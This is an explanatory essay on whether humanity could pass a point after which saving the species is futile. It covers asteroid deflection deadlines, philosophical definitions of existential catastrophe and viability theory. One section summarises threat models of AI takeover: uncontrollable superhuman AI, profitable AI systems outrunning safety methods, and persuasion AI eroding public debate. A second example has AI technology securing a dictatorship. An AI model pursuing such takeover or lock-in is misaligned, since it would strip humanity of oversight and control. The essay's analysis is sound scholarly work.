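# Could humanity pass a point after which saving the species is futile?

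## What the question asks

Human extinction means that the last human being dies and leaves no successors who carry on what mattered about humanity. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) point out that over 99 per cent of all species that ever existed are now extinct. These include other members of the human genus, such as *Homo erectus*, which lasted more than 1.7 million years, and *Homo habilis*, which lasted about 700,000 years. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years.

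Scholars who study extinction mostly ask what could cause it and how likely it is. The question here is narrower. Could there be a time when people are still alive, perhaps in large numbers, but nothing they do will save the species? If so, would it be pointless for them to try? The answer matters in practice. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) observe that assessing an existential risk can change it, because people who take a threat seriously may work harder to reduce it. People who believe the species is doomed would presumably work less hard, and if they were wrong, their belief could help cause extinction.

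### The terms

An asteroid impact, for example, could cause human extinction. An asteroid about ten kilometres across struck the Earth 66 million years ago, but it is disputed whether another of that size would leave nobody alive. Objects that large arrive about once every 100 million years, according to the National Academies' *Origins, Worlds, and Life* (2023).

Civilisational collapse is a worldwide loss of population, industry and political order that leaves survivors. A nuclear war could cause one if smoke from burning cities dimmed sunlight for years and harvests failed across the world. Billions might starve, but some people would survive.

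An existential catastrophe destroys most of the value that humanity's future could have had, by extinction or otherwise. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts such catastrophes into extinction, a collapse without recovery, and a dystopia without recovery, in which civilisation continues in a terrible form. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, summarising Ord, gives the example of a totalitarian regime that spans the world. Nobody need die out for that to count. Conversely, a collapse with billions of deaths may not count: the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, has an entry on the term which requires the collapse to be both global and irreversible. (Philosophers dispute the exact definition, and Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the candidates.)

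An outcome is irrecoverable if no available course of action leads back to a good future. Suppose a few million people survive a collapse. The outcome is recoverable if their descendants can rebuild, even if that takes a dreadful thousand years, but irrecoverable if the survivors lack something rebuilding requires and can never get it. The two worlds might look exactly alike on the day after the collapse.

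The question is about a point of no return, the moment after which a given group, with given means, can no longer avert a given outcome. The outcome may come much later. An asteroid is a good example because the rules of its motion are so well understood.

### A deadline years before the disaster

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024. It is about 60 metres across, far too small to threaten the species. For a few weeks it seemed to have a small chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032. Further observations ruled that out but left a chance of about 4 per cent that it would hit the Moon. In *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4*, Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues (2025) worked out what it would take to prevent the lunar impact.

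Deflecting an asteroid means changing its speed slightly, so that it arrives at the crossing point a little early or late. A late push has to be much harder than an early one, because the small difference has less time to grow into a wide miss. But as a rule of thumb, changing the asteroid's speed by more than a tenth of its escape velocity (the speed at which material leaves its surface for good) may break it into pieces that stay on course. For an asteroid of the median estimated mass, that limit was about 0.34 centimetres per second. How far the asteroid had to move depended on where it would strike, since the band of tracks ending on the Moon was 2,628 kilometres wide.

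| Distance the asteroid must move | Push needed in November 2028 | Push needed about 50 days before impact | Latest push that keeps a median-mass asteroid whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full width of the band | 0.22 cm/s | 310 cm/s | Start of March 2029 |
| Half the width | 0.11 cm/s | 155 cm/s | End of November 2029 |
| A tenth of the width | 0.022 cm/s | 31 cm/s | Mid-July 2031 |

In the hardest case, the chance of a clean deflection ends in early March 2029, more than three and a half years before the impact. Nothing visible happens on that day. The date also depends on the asteroid's mass, which nobody had measured. At the lightest plausible mass, the hardest case required too strong a push for a clean deflection even in November 2028, the best moment available. People could not have known from the date alone whether a clean deflection was still possible.

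Barbee and his co-authors judged deflection missions impractical, but they found that a spacecraft launched as late as April 2032 could still break the asteroid into small, widely scattered fragments. A point of no return therefore always depends on the methods available. In February 2026, the James Webb Space Telescope found the asteroid again. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) predicts that it will pass 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, with an uncertainty of 800 kilometres, so there had never been an impact to prevent. Anyone who argues that the deadline for preventing an outcome has passed also has to show that the outcome would have happened without intervention.

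The people who must decide face an even earlier date. SciTechDaily's *NASA Confronts 72% Asteroid Impact Probability* describes a fictional case that American agencies rehearsed in April 2024, in which an asteroid has a 72 per cent chance of hitting the Earth and then moves too close to the Sun for anyone to observe it for seven months. NASA's handout dates the possible impact to 12 July 2038 and lists the last deflection launch in August 2034. The list doesn't prove that a later launch would fail, but its last opportunity comes nearly four years before the possible impact, and someone has to build the spacecraft before then.

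### Three things "futile" could mean

Effort is futile, as the word is used here, when it cannot change the chance of success enough to matter. People use "futile" for at least three different situations, and another asteroid exercise contains two of them. Barbee, Benson and colleagues (2021), in *Space Mission Options for the 2021 PDC Hypothetical Asteroid Impact Scenario*, considered an imaginary asteroid that astronomers find only six months before it may strike the Earth. Its size could be anything from about 35 to 700 metres.

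"Futile" may mean that nothing anyone could do would work. The planners looked at breaking the asteroid up with a nuclear explosive because there was too little time to deflect it. For the largest and heaviest simulated asteroid, the explosion would have had to equal 226,000 megatons of TNT, which they called completely impractical. The device they thought a rocket could deliver had a yield of 4.5 megatons. This shows only that no method the planners considered would work, and it is very hard to show that nothing anyone could possibly do would work.

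It may also mean that nothing the people who would act can do would work. In about 64 per cent of the simulated cases the 4.5-megaton device would have been powerful enough, and a successful mission would have cut the chance of an impact from 5 per cent to about 1.8 per cent. But no rocket and device were standing ready, and the planners said that with the launch arrangements of 2021 nobody could have sent any spacecraft in time. The same problem is greater for larger asteroids. People have so far shifted one asteroid's orbit, in a test that crashed a spacecraft into it. Live Science's *Could scientists stop a 'planet killer' asteroid from hitting Earth?* reports an estimate that deflecting an asteroid 1.5 kilometres wide would take between 565 and 1,266 such impacts, with all the spacecraft launched together. That is physically possible, but nobody has the rockets to do it.

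Politics can rule out an option as firmly as a lack of hardware can. *2019 PDC Mitigation Mission Options* (Barbee, Chodas and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier exercise in which, at one stage, the nuclear devices had not been launched because of a controversy "that was not resolved in time". Someone who knew only the physics would have thought the asteroid could be stopped.

People also call an effort futile when it could work but is not worth its cost. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors argue that reducing natural dangers to the species may still be worth the money, depending on how much one values future generations, but that the same money might do more good against human-made dangers. Someone who declines to pay for either reason is setting priorities, and can still accept that the effort would help.

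A "threshold" is a measurable value, such as a temperature or a population size, that someone proposes as the mark of a point of no return. The word fits some of these three uses better than others. It fits best where nothing anyone could do would work, because the outcome then depends only on the state of the world. Where the limit lies in the people who would act, a threshold makes sense only if it specifies those people and their means. For example, the asteroid that nobody could have reached in 2021 might be within reach of an agency able to launch within two to six weeks. For a judgement about cost, the word is misleading, because the break-even point moves when rockets become cheaper or people come to care more about their descendants, even though nothing about the asteroid has changed.

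A low chance of survival does not by itself make effort futile. Effort is futile if humanity has a 1 per cent chance of survival whatever anyone does. But if effort would raise that chance to 3 per cent, it would triple the chance of survival, even though failure would still be far more likely. Anyone who argues for giving up has to show that effort would not change the chance, not just that the chance is small.

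### What is known about causes and likelihood

The most convenient recent survey of the dangers is *Extinction of the human species* (2025), in which Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge reviews what could kill everyone and how likely that is. He concludes that extinction from natural causes is extremely unlikely, and the data on those causes are comparatively good. The risks from human-made dangers are far less certain, and many of these dangers seem able to cause a global disaster but not to kill everyone on their own.

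The asteroid figures are the ones in the review based most closely on observation. Astronomers have tracked about 95 per cent of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide, which gives an estimated 1 in 120,000 chance that one of them will hit Earth in the coming century. For natural pandemics, ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that sets out a plausible route to extinction. He thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would badly weaken the survivors' ability to deal with other threats. This idea recurs in the review. Several disasters, together or in succession, seem a more plausible cause of extinction than any single one, but their risk is also much harder to estimate.

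Estimates of the extinction risk from engineered diseases and artificial intelligence are opinions. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that scholars must "fumble in the dark with what we have". One pair of researchers calls the likelihood of extinction from an engineered pathogen "extremely low", while Ord puts it as high as 1 in 30 for the coming century. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad. Many leading researchers consider such outcomes highly unlikely. Ord's overall figure for an existential catastrophe this century is one in six, and a group of experts surveyed in 2008 arrived at 19 per cent for extinction before 2100. The similarity of these two figures is weak support for either, since people in a small field read and influence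 one another.

Beard and his co-authors reviewed 66 sources on existential risk and found that 45 per cent relied at least partly on somebody's subjective opinion, including every source that dealt with AI. Using a model doesn't guarantee agreement. Two estimates of the risk that laboratory work on influenza might start a pandemic used the same simple model but differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

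### Why the evidence has to come from several places

Researchers have no past extinctions of *Homo sapiens* to count, so they ask which rates of extinction would fit the species' long survival. If the chance of extinction is constant at a rate μ per year, the probability of surviving *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). At a rate of about 1 in 14,000 per year, the probability of surviving 200,000 years is roughly one in a million, so Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors treat higher natural rates as all but excluded. If one accepts less certainty and counts the two million years of the whole genus *Homo*, the upper limit on the rate falls to 1 in 870,000 per year.

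Only survivors can do this calculation, so a long record of survival may reflect luck. The three researchers tested this objection by modelling how long a species takes to become able to study its own past. If that ability arises by chance at a steady rate, the limit shifts by less than a factor of two. The bias becomes serious only if the ability can practically never arise early, which they find implausible.

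A stronger limitation is that the record covers two hundred thousand years without nuclear weapons, so it cannot be used to estimate the risk from them. The paper gives a rough illustration using President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 were between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in that year was more than four times the paper's most cautious upper limit on the annual risk from natural causes. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption that no existing record could confirm or refute.

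Nobody would be left to record human extinction. The astronomer Carl Sagan, whom Beard and his co-authors quote, remarked that apocalyptic predictions do not allow experimental verification, "at least not more than once". A point of no return would be even harder to observe than extinction, because identifying one requires knowing whether actions that people did not take would have saved them. A visitor who found the Earth empty could establish that humanity had died out, but would need further argument to show that its extinction had become unavoidable on a certain date.

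So the evidence has to come from partial substitutes. Where the rules of a system are known, as with an asteroid, researchers can use a model to calculate the date. Biologists have watched small populations of other animals die out, and historians can study societies that fell and left survivors. Climate models and tests of present AI systems provide some evidence about dangers that have no precedent. Doctors and conservationists already have to decide when a patient or species is past help. Unlike anyone judging the fate of humanity, they can compare their decisions with what happened to later patients and other species.

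## How philosophers define an irrecoverable loss

Anyone who says that humanity has passed a point of no return has to say what it has lost. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) distinguished disasters by whether their victims can recover. People recover from an "endurable" disaster or find ways of coping with it. A "terminal" disaster kills them, or cripples them so badly and irreversibly that they can no longer live the sort of life they hope for. A life sentence in prison is terminal for one person, and genocide is terminal for a people. Bostrom called a risk existential if it is terminal for all of humanity, either wiping out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail[ing] its potential".

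Bostrom classed a disaster as endurable if humanity could eventually recover from it, however much suffering it caused. He put a conventional world war and a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade in this group, though he called both extremely horrible. A comfortable civilisation, however, could be heading for a terminal loss. His "whimper" category covers a highly advanced civilisation that develops gradually but irrevocably towards losing nearly everything people value, and it would pass its point of no return without a disaster to mark the date.

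Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, reworded the definition. An existential risk now threatened either premature extinction or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development", where "its" again refers to intelligent life from Earth. He distinguished four ways this could happen:

- Humanity dies out early.
- It survives but never reaches technological maturity, by which he means nearly the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve.
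- It reaches technological maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed".
- It reaches maturity with good prospects and then ruins them.

"Irremediably" means that nobody could feasibly fix the flaw afterwards. That is a weaker condition than impossibility, and Bostrom does not say how much weaker. He does say that anyone who describes a permanent collapse must explain why people would not rebuild, since one might expect them to do so even after a complete collapse.

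### From potential to expected value

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) tests Bostrom's definition on two imaginary dictatorships. The first takes over the world and watches everyone so closely that nobody can ever rebel. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano makes farming impossible for decades and the last people die. The eruption causes the extinction, but the takeover did most of the damage, because after it something was bound to wipe humanity out eventually. Bostrom's definition correctly counts the takeover as the existential catastrophe, since humanity's potential was gone once the regime was secure.

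The second dictatorship leaves humanity a slight chance of escape, which creates a problem for defining an existential catastrophe as a permanent loss of potential. If the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, it is hard to explain why people should try to prevent it for exactly the same reasons as the first. If it is one, and people later escape and recover, the loss was not permanent.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore proposed to count an event as an existential catastrophe if it destroys much of the future's expected value, which is the sum of the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability. By this definition, the second takeover is an existential catastrophe because it makes nearly all the good futures unlikely. If the regime later closes off the last chance of escape, that is a second existential catastrophe, because it destroys most of the little expected value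 that was left. If people escape instead, their escape is an "existential eucatastrophe", Cotton-Barratt and Ord's term for an event that greatly increases the future's expected value.

People can therefore live through an existential catastrophe and still have something to save, so the term does not imply that their situation is hopeless.

Ord returned to the language of potential in his 2020 book, where he defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. On his account, extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia all lock humanity into a bad set of futures. A contributor to the forum discussion *How would you define "existential risk?"* (2021) points out that Ord deliberately does not define how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. An unrecoverable dystopia need not last forever. *Longtermist (especially x-risk)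 terminology has biasing assumptions* (2022), by the pseudonymous forum writer Arepo, quotes a passage from the book in which Ord writes that such regimes must eventually end, but that humanity would then be much more likely to fall into extinction or collapse than to fulfil its potential.

### Greaves's definition, step by step

The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves begins with the simplest definition, that an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. This definition is too broad. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. The end of *Homo sapiens* also would not matter in the same way if the species had evolved into another, or if successors with the same intelligence and capacity for feeling had replaced it. The best version of the definition is therefore something like "the premature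 extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth".

Even that version leaves out cases that worry people for the same reasons. Survivors of a nuclear war might live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing extinction any closer. To include such cases, Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. She acknowledges that this definition works only if premature extinction would be enormously bad. Some philosophers doubt that it would be, for example because they do not think that people who never exist have lost anything. They would need a different standard of comparison.

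How bad an event is can depend on when one judges it. One option is to wait and see whether the event in fact causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's value, and to call it an existential catastrophe if it does. Nobody can apply this test at the time, since a dictatorship that looks permanent may fall. The test also has strange implications. Suppose helping someone across a road slightly changes the timing of later events, which changes who is born, and one of those people takes over the world a century later. Helping someone across the road would then have been an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little odd but not absurd, because nobody could have predicted the result, so nobody would have had reason to act differently.

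Her preferred option is to judge an event by the prospects at the time. In slightly simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(now) − E(C) > α × (E(now) − E(X))

E(now) is the expected value of the future, using the probabilities that a particular person's evidence supports at a particular time. E(C) is the expected value if the event happens, and E(X) is the expected value if humanity instead went extinct immediately but painlessly. The bracket on the right is therefore the expected value humanity stands to lose, and the left-hand side is how much of it the event would remove. Alpha (α) is the fraction of that value that counts as a large loss. Greaves says that either 90 or 50 per cent would be reasonable. She thinks this vagueness is desirable because the ordinary idea of an existential catastrophe is vague in the same way.

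The choice of α matters more than that remark suggests. Suppose that after a collapse, the survivors will either regain all the prospects humanity had before or end up no better off than if everyone had died. The fraction of expected value lost is then the chance that they fail to recover. With α at 90 per cent, the collapse is an existential catastrophe if their chance of recovery is below 10 per cent, but with α at 50 per cent, it is one even if that chance is 45 per cent. Survivors with a 45 per cent chance of recovery are not doomed, and their efforts might matter more than those of almost anyone before them.

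### Why "potential" comes to the same thing

Greaves argues that definitions in terms of potential, when made precise, become definitions in terms of expected value. She considers three possible meanings of "potential".

If humanity's potential means the value of the best future that is still possible, then no event would ever destroy any of it, because hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle put humanity back together atom by atom. One can dismiss such possibilities as unrealistic, but that means their probability is tiny, so the definition now depends on probabilities. The natural next step is to weight each future by how likely it is, which gives expected value again.

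The last option is to define potential as the expected value of the future if humanity took the best available course of action. Greaves rejects this too. People fear many outcomes because nobody expects humanity to act well, and a measure that assumes good conduct leaves those outcomes out.

That is a good reason for someone ranking dangers, but a weaker one for someone asking whether a loss is irrecoverable, which depends on what people could do rather than what they probably will do. Suppose a government could end an arms race but almost certainly won't. Its people have poor prospects, and by Greaves's inequality they may already have suffered an existential catastrophe. But they have not passed a point of no return, because the government could still save them. The reading Greaves sets aside is therefore better suited to judging whether a loss is irrecoverable.

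### A loss that nobody notices

Greaves's most useful example for this subject is Secret Lock-in. A lock-in is an arrangement that those living under it can no longer change. In the example, a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for most people. They organise a resistance movement and hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But the regime is kept in place by powerful AI technology, and nobody will ever be able to remove it. Only the dictatorship's inner core knows this. Everyone else may go on hoping for the rest of human history, because their evidence supports hope even though the regime will never fall.

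Suppose that people one day discover the truth, and their estimate of the future's value drops enormously. Greaves thinks it is better to say that the existential catastrophe happened when the dictatorship took over, and that the discovery merely informed people of it. Whether her inequality implies this depends on what it means to "suppose" that an event happens.

One way to suppose that an event happens is to treat it as news. Philosophers call this conditioning, which means discarding every possibility in which the event does not happen and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Say that people under the regime had put the chance of a permanent lock-in at 10 per cent. Conditioning on the discovery of strong evidence for one raises that figure to nearly 100 per cent. The expected value of the future then falls sharply, so on this method the discovery itself counts as an existential catastrophe.

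The other way is to treat the event as a change in the world and ask what it would cause. Greaves uses a version of this called counterfactual imaging. Finding evidence of a lock-in does not make the regime any stronger, so the probability of a lock-in stays at 10 per cent. In the other 90 per cent of cases, people have found evidence that misleads them. The discovery is therefore not a catastrophe in itself. But if the misleading evidence persuaded people to stop resisting a regime they could have overthrown, the resulting loss would count, because the discovery would have caused it.

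If we suppose only that a dictatorship takes over, and people's evidence makes a lock-in unlikely, the drop in expected value may be too small for the takeover to count as an existential catastrophe. It clearly counts as one only if we suppose everything that happened, including the lock-in that nobody could see. Greaves accepts that her verdicts are relative to a person and a time, so the inner core and the resistance can reach different verdicts and both be correct.

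Objective probabilities avoid this problem, because the true chance of recovery can be close to zero whatever anyone believes. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use them in their definition. In the online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, one of them explains that they did so to keep discovering a danger from counting as the catastrophe itself. A reader had pointed out that people could otherwise keep the expected value of the future high by refusing to investigate the dangers. But an objective probability of escaping a dictatorship is hard to define. The same author suggests imagining an outside observer who is well informed but not perfectly informed. Greaves considers using the probabilities that belong to a large-scale description of the world, under which a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads even if physics fixes the result in advance. She prefers probabilities that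 depend on evidence, mainly because the world can be described at many levels and there is no obvious way to choose between them.

On either approach, humanity can pass a point of no return without knowing it. For example, if a technology permanently secured a regime in a way that even its rulers did not understand, nobody would know that the point had passed. A definition that tied the catastrophe to the moment when people revised their beliefs would exclude even extinction, because nobody would be left to revise them.

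The resistance's efforts in this case are futile because they cannot change the outcome, but they are not unreasonable, since the members have good grounds for thinking they might succeed. Showing that an effort could never have worked therefore does not show that it was a mistake to make it.

### Must the loss be permanent?

No one can be certain that a loss is permanent while it might still be reversed. Requiring that recovery be strictly impossible would exclude even extinction, since a quantum fluctuation could conceivably recreate humanity. So in practice "permanent" has to mean something like "very unlikely ever to end".

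Greaves describes a dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, though there is about a 1 per cent chance that somebody will overthrow it. She thinks this chance of recovery is too small to stop the takeover from being an existential catastrophe. That seems right, because someone deciding how hard to resist the takeover would hardly resist less after learning of that chance.

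The same dictatorship is less clearly irrecoverable, because that depends on where the 1 per cent chance of recovery comes from. It might be the chance that a well-organised uprising succeeds. In that case people can act to bring about a good future, but those who believe the lock-in is complete will miss their chance. Or it might be the chance that the rulers' heirs fall out among themselves, which the population can do nothing to encourage. Recovery is then possible, but resistance is still futile. Since the probability is the same in both cases, we cannot tell from it alone whether people can do anything to bring about recovery.

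Arepo thinks the category of unrecoverable states is unnecessary, because if "unrecoverable" means "unlikely to recover", it differs from "recoverable" only by degree. On some assumptions, humanity's chance of a very good long-term future is already so low that the present would count as unrecoverable. Arepo also finds it hard to imagine a realistic dictatorship or resource shortage so hard to escape that someone who cared only about expected value would give up. In the forum discussion mentioned above, Zach Stein-Perlman similarly advises against sorting risks into existential and non-existential when what matters is how much expected value they would destroy.

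These objections succeed against any sharp line drawn through the probabilities, but not against a distinction based on whether people can affect the chance.

Greaves includes the word "permanent" in her final definition to exclude losses confined to a limited period. She imagines a sadist who creates an enormous number of people in this century, all of whom suffer unrelieved torture. They leave no descendants, and the sadist dies. With enough victims, the loss of value could be as great as that from extinction, even though life would return to normal after 2200. She excludes this case because the dangers that worry people in practice would lower the value of the whole future. She mentions irreversibility separately, as a further condition that one might add. The word "permanent" can easily hide the difference between a loss that extends across the whole future and one that nobody can undo.

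### Whose idea of a good future?

All the definitions except the simplest refer to value, desirable development or potential, and people disagree about what makes a future good. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that this makes the definitions unsuitable for studying risk. They are criticising what they call the techno-utopian approach, a cluster of ideas that includes the hope of moving beyond human biology and the aim of maximising total well-being.

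Their clearest example is a future in which people live sustainably and as equals for a billion years without much new technology. Under Bostrom's scheme this is permanent stagnation, which puts it in the same class of disaster as extinction in a nuclear war. Many people would find that bizarre. Cremer and Kemp similarly criticize Ord's idea of unrecoverable collapse, which they read as a permanent return to life without agriculture. They say Ord does not explain why farming would bring humanity closer to fulfilling its potential, and someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality might disagree that it would.

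They think leaving "value" undefined doesn't solve the problem, because assumptions can then enter unnoticed. Bostrom's commitment to technological maturity is explicit, so readers can at least see what to reject. They also find Ord's advice circular. He says humanity should first make itself safe and only then reflect at length on what its potential is, but people cannot identify threats to their potential until they have some idea of what it consists of. Finally, they ask how likely a loss must be to be permanent before it counts, which the definitions do not specify.

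*Calamity Theory*, a book by other critics, objects that Bostrom classed genocide as terminal only for the people who suffer it. Its chapter *Endgame Philosophy* argues that those who commit genocide try to remove some ways of being human from the Earth for good, and that this fits his definition of a permanent constraint on humanity's potential.

Bostrom had already conceded in 2013 that the concept of existential risk is partly evaluative, but he wrote that some judgements are not controversial. Almost everyone would agree that things had gone badly wrong if a small population lived miserably in a wrecked environment while great technological powers went unused. He also had an answer for people who are unsure what to value, which is that they have reason to keep their options open so that later, wiser people can choose. An existential catastrophe would take that choice away.

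The argument for keeping options open works well against extinction, which closes off every option at once. It helps less when keeping one option open means closing another. Cremer and Kemp point out that some people see rapid technological progress as a risk, while others see slowing it as a risk. They add that nobody wants to preserve every option, since some are dystopias.

Greaves gives a different reply, which is that she doesn't see that either a purely factual definition of existential catastrophe or one in terms of value makes discussion clearly easier. If people agreed on a factual definition, they would still disagree about how bad the events that met it were, whereas with a definition in terms of value they agree about how bad an existential catastrophe is but disagree about which events are examples.

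Cremer and Kemp propose that scholars study the probability of extinction and of global catastrophes separately from the ethics of extinction and the question of which societies are good. That seems the better way to find a point of no return. Once someone has named an outcome, such as the death of the last human or the end of farming everywhere, whether people can still avert it is a question of fact, even if they disagree about how much it matters. Phrases like "permanent ruin" bring back the disagreement over values, because two people may accept the same forecast and differ over whether it describes ruin.

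Agreement about values would still not locate a threshold, because α is a fraction of expected value, which cannot be measured directly from population or temperature. Suppose two people share the same values, set α at 90 per cent and consider the same collapse, after which the survivors will either recover fully or gain nothing. One gives the survivors a 5 per cent chance of recovery and calls the collapse an existential catastrophe. The other gives them a 20 per cent chance and does not. Refining the definition will not settle who is right, because that depends on how many people are left, what they know and what resources they have.

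## A point of no return depends on what people can still do

The date after which people can no longer prevent a disaster depends on the means they have left, as does survivors' ability to recover from a collapse. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of artificial intelligence, applied this idea to AI in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), an essay on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. He argued that the date that matters, for example to someone choosing a career, is when people who work to reduce the risk from AI "lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk", because work that takes effect after that would be too late. That date could come well before AI takes control of the world, and might be years before an AI holds any political power.

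In one of his three examples, a developer has built a superhuman AI and keeps it confined, but nobody knows how to make such a system pursue the goals its makers intend. Rival developers will soon release their own versions, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger. Conquest by AI might take years, but people could oppose it only with another AI that they couldn't trust either.

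In another example, many AI systems, none of them very capable, have spread through the economy and are improving much faster than the methods for keeping them safe. They are so profitable that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow their development or keep them out of positions of power.

Kokotajlo's remaining example is an AI that is good at little besides persuasion. In this scenario, factions with more money and data have used such tools to make public debate so tribal that neither governments nor AI developers will take warnings seriously. Or the community of people giving the warnings may have broken up or become worse at finding the truth.

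Kokotajlo quotes a similar remark by Ord, who said people should focus on "the time when you can do something about it" rather than the time of the event. Ord was thinking of cases such as climate change, where the effects come long after the actions that cause them.

The examples are not equally final. If a group of campaigners falls apart, it loses its influence, but other people may still be able to do what it was trying to do. Political opposition can also fade. The essay *AI timelines and points of no return* proposes a "soft" point at which governments no longer have the will to turn AI off. One reader objected that political will comes and goes, and asked in what sense its absence could be a point of no return. Only the example of the rival developers comes close to a situation in which nobody could change the outcome, and even there the rivals could still decide to stop.

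### The ball and the net

The essay also appeared on the discussion site LessWrong, which later awarded Zack M. Davis a $100 prize for his criticism of it, as part of a *2020 Review* of that year's posts. Davis agreed that the time to prevent something comes before it happens, but he objected that the essay seemed to treat a point of no return as a feature of the world, when it exists only relative to a class of interventions.

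He asked readers to imagine a one-kilogram ball falling towards the ground, and asked when it becomes too late to stop it. The answer depends on what people can use to stop it. Suppose they have a net that holds as long as the ball's momentum (its mass times its speed) is no more than 49 kilogram-metres per second. The ball starts from rest and gains 9.8 metres per second of speed every second, so the net works for the first five seconds and fails after that. A net twice as strong would give them ten seconds. Nobody could use the deadline to decide how strong a net to buy, because the deadline depends on the net. Kokotajlo replied that he agreed, and that his essay had always referred to a particular "we".

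Davis also doubted that the point of no return would have a single date. An AI takeover would be a physical event that a later historian could date. But in the discussion of Kokotajlo's essay, he argued that people lose influence over such an event little by little, and that anyone as pessimistic as Kokotajlo should think most of it is already gone. In his view, people lost some when OpenAI launched, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on the problem in 1960, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. He thought it would be surprising, and would need explaining, if one moment stood out as the one when everything went wrong.

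Kokotajlo answered that he had meant the loss to be relative to the influence a group has now. Even if it had far more influence five years ago, the point of no return comes when "what little influence we have left mostly dries up". (The original essay did mention that control might slip away gradually, and that this might have begun years ago.)

This definition suits someone planning a career, who can only use the influence that remains. It works less well for deciding whether humanity can still be saved, because it always puts the point of no return in the future. Suppose a group could once have cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points and can now cut it by one. By Kokotajlo's definition, it has not reached its point of no return, although it has lost nine tenths of its influence. The same might be true of a group that never had more than a tenth of a point to lose. Whether a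 case is hopeless depends on whether the people concerned can still avert the outcome with the means they have, however much they could have done before.

A list of what people can still do can also include too much. Another participant pointed out that anyone "could" type in the code of a safe superhuman AI, if they happened to know what to type. If that counts as something people can do, there is practically never a point of no return. A useful list therefore has to leave out actions that are physically possible but that nobody would know how to choose.

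### The viability kernel and the capture basin

Mathematicians can state exactly how a deadline depends on the available actions. Viability theory, which Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators developed, studies how to keep a changing system within acceptable limits. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) sets out the theory's two main concepts. Both require a rule for how the system changes and a set of available actions, labelled U.

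- The viability kernel of a set of acceptable states contains every state from which some course of action drawn from U keeps the system acceptable for ever.
- The capture basin of a target contains every state from which some course of action drawn from U reaches the target in a finite time, however long that is.

A state belongs to the kernel if at least one course of action works. People in that state may still perish, because they may not find a course that works or agree to follow it. Placing a state outside the kernel is a much stronger claim, since it means that every possible course of action eventually fails.

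Both sets can change when the available actions change, even if the world stays the same, which is why their notation includes the letter U. If the asteroid 2024 YR4 had been on course for the Moon, the option of breaking it up would, in the hardest case, have kept the asteroid in the capture basin of "no lunar impact" about three years longer than deflection alone.

### How effort moves a threshold

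A small invented example makes the dependence easier to see. Suppose a number *x* measures the damage to the conditions that a society lives on, and the society is ruined when *x* reaches 1. Damage grows continuously at 5 per cent of itself per year. The society's effort *u* removes damage, but it can remove at most 0.02 per year:

d*x*/d*t* = 0.05*x* − *u*, with *u* between 0 and 0.02

At *x* = 0.4, damage grows by 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 per year, which is the most that full effort can remove. Below 0.4 the society can reduce the damage, but above 0.4 the damage grows every year even at full effort. The viability kernel therefore runs from 0 to 0.4.

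Suppose the society only begins to act when *x* is 0.5. Under full effort, the damage after *t* years is

*x*(*t*) = 0.4 + 0.1e^(0.05*t*)

This reaches 1 when e^(0.05*t*) equals 6, after about 36 years. The society passed its point of no return before it began to act, but it will live for more than a third of a century before it is ruined. If it could do more each year, the threshold would be higher:

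| Most damage the society can remove per year | Threshold | What happens from *x* = 0.5 under full effort |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Ruin after about 14 years |
| 0.02 | 0.4 | Ruin after about 36 years |
| 0.03 | 0.6 | No damage left after about 36 years |
| 0.04 | 0.8 | No damage left after about 20 years |

Doubling the available effort from 0.02 to 0.04 makes *x* = 0.5 recoverable, even though the damage is the same. So whether 0.5 is past the point of no return depends on how much effort is available.

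The timing of extra help also matters. Suppose the society can remove only 0.02 per year today but will later be able to remove 0.04, perhaps because a neighbour joins in. If it makes full effort in the meantime, the damage stays below 0.8 for almost 28 years, and help that arrives within that time can still save it. If it gives up, the damage passes 0.8 after a little more than nine years. Its present effort can never succeed alone, but it roughly triples the time in which help could arrive, so a society that stopped trying because the equation showed it was doomed might lose its only chance of survival.

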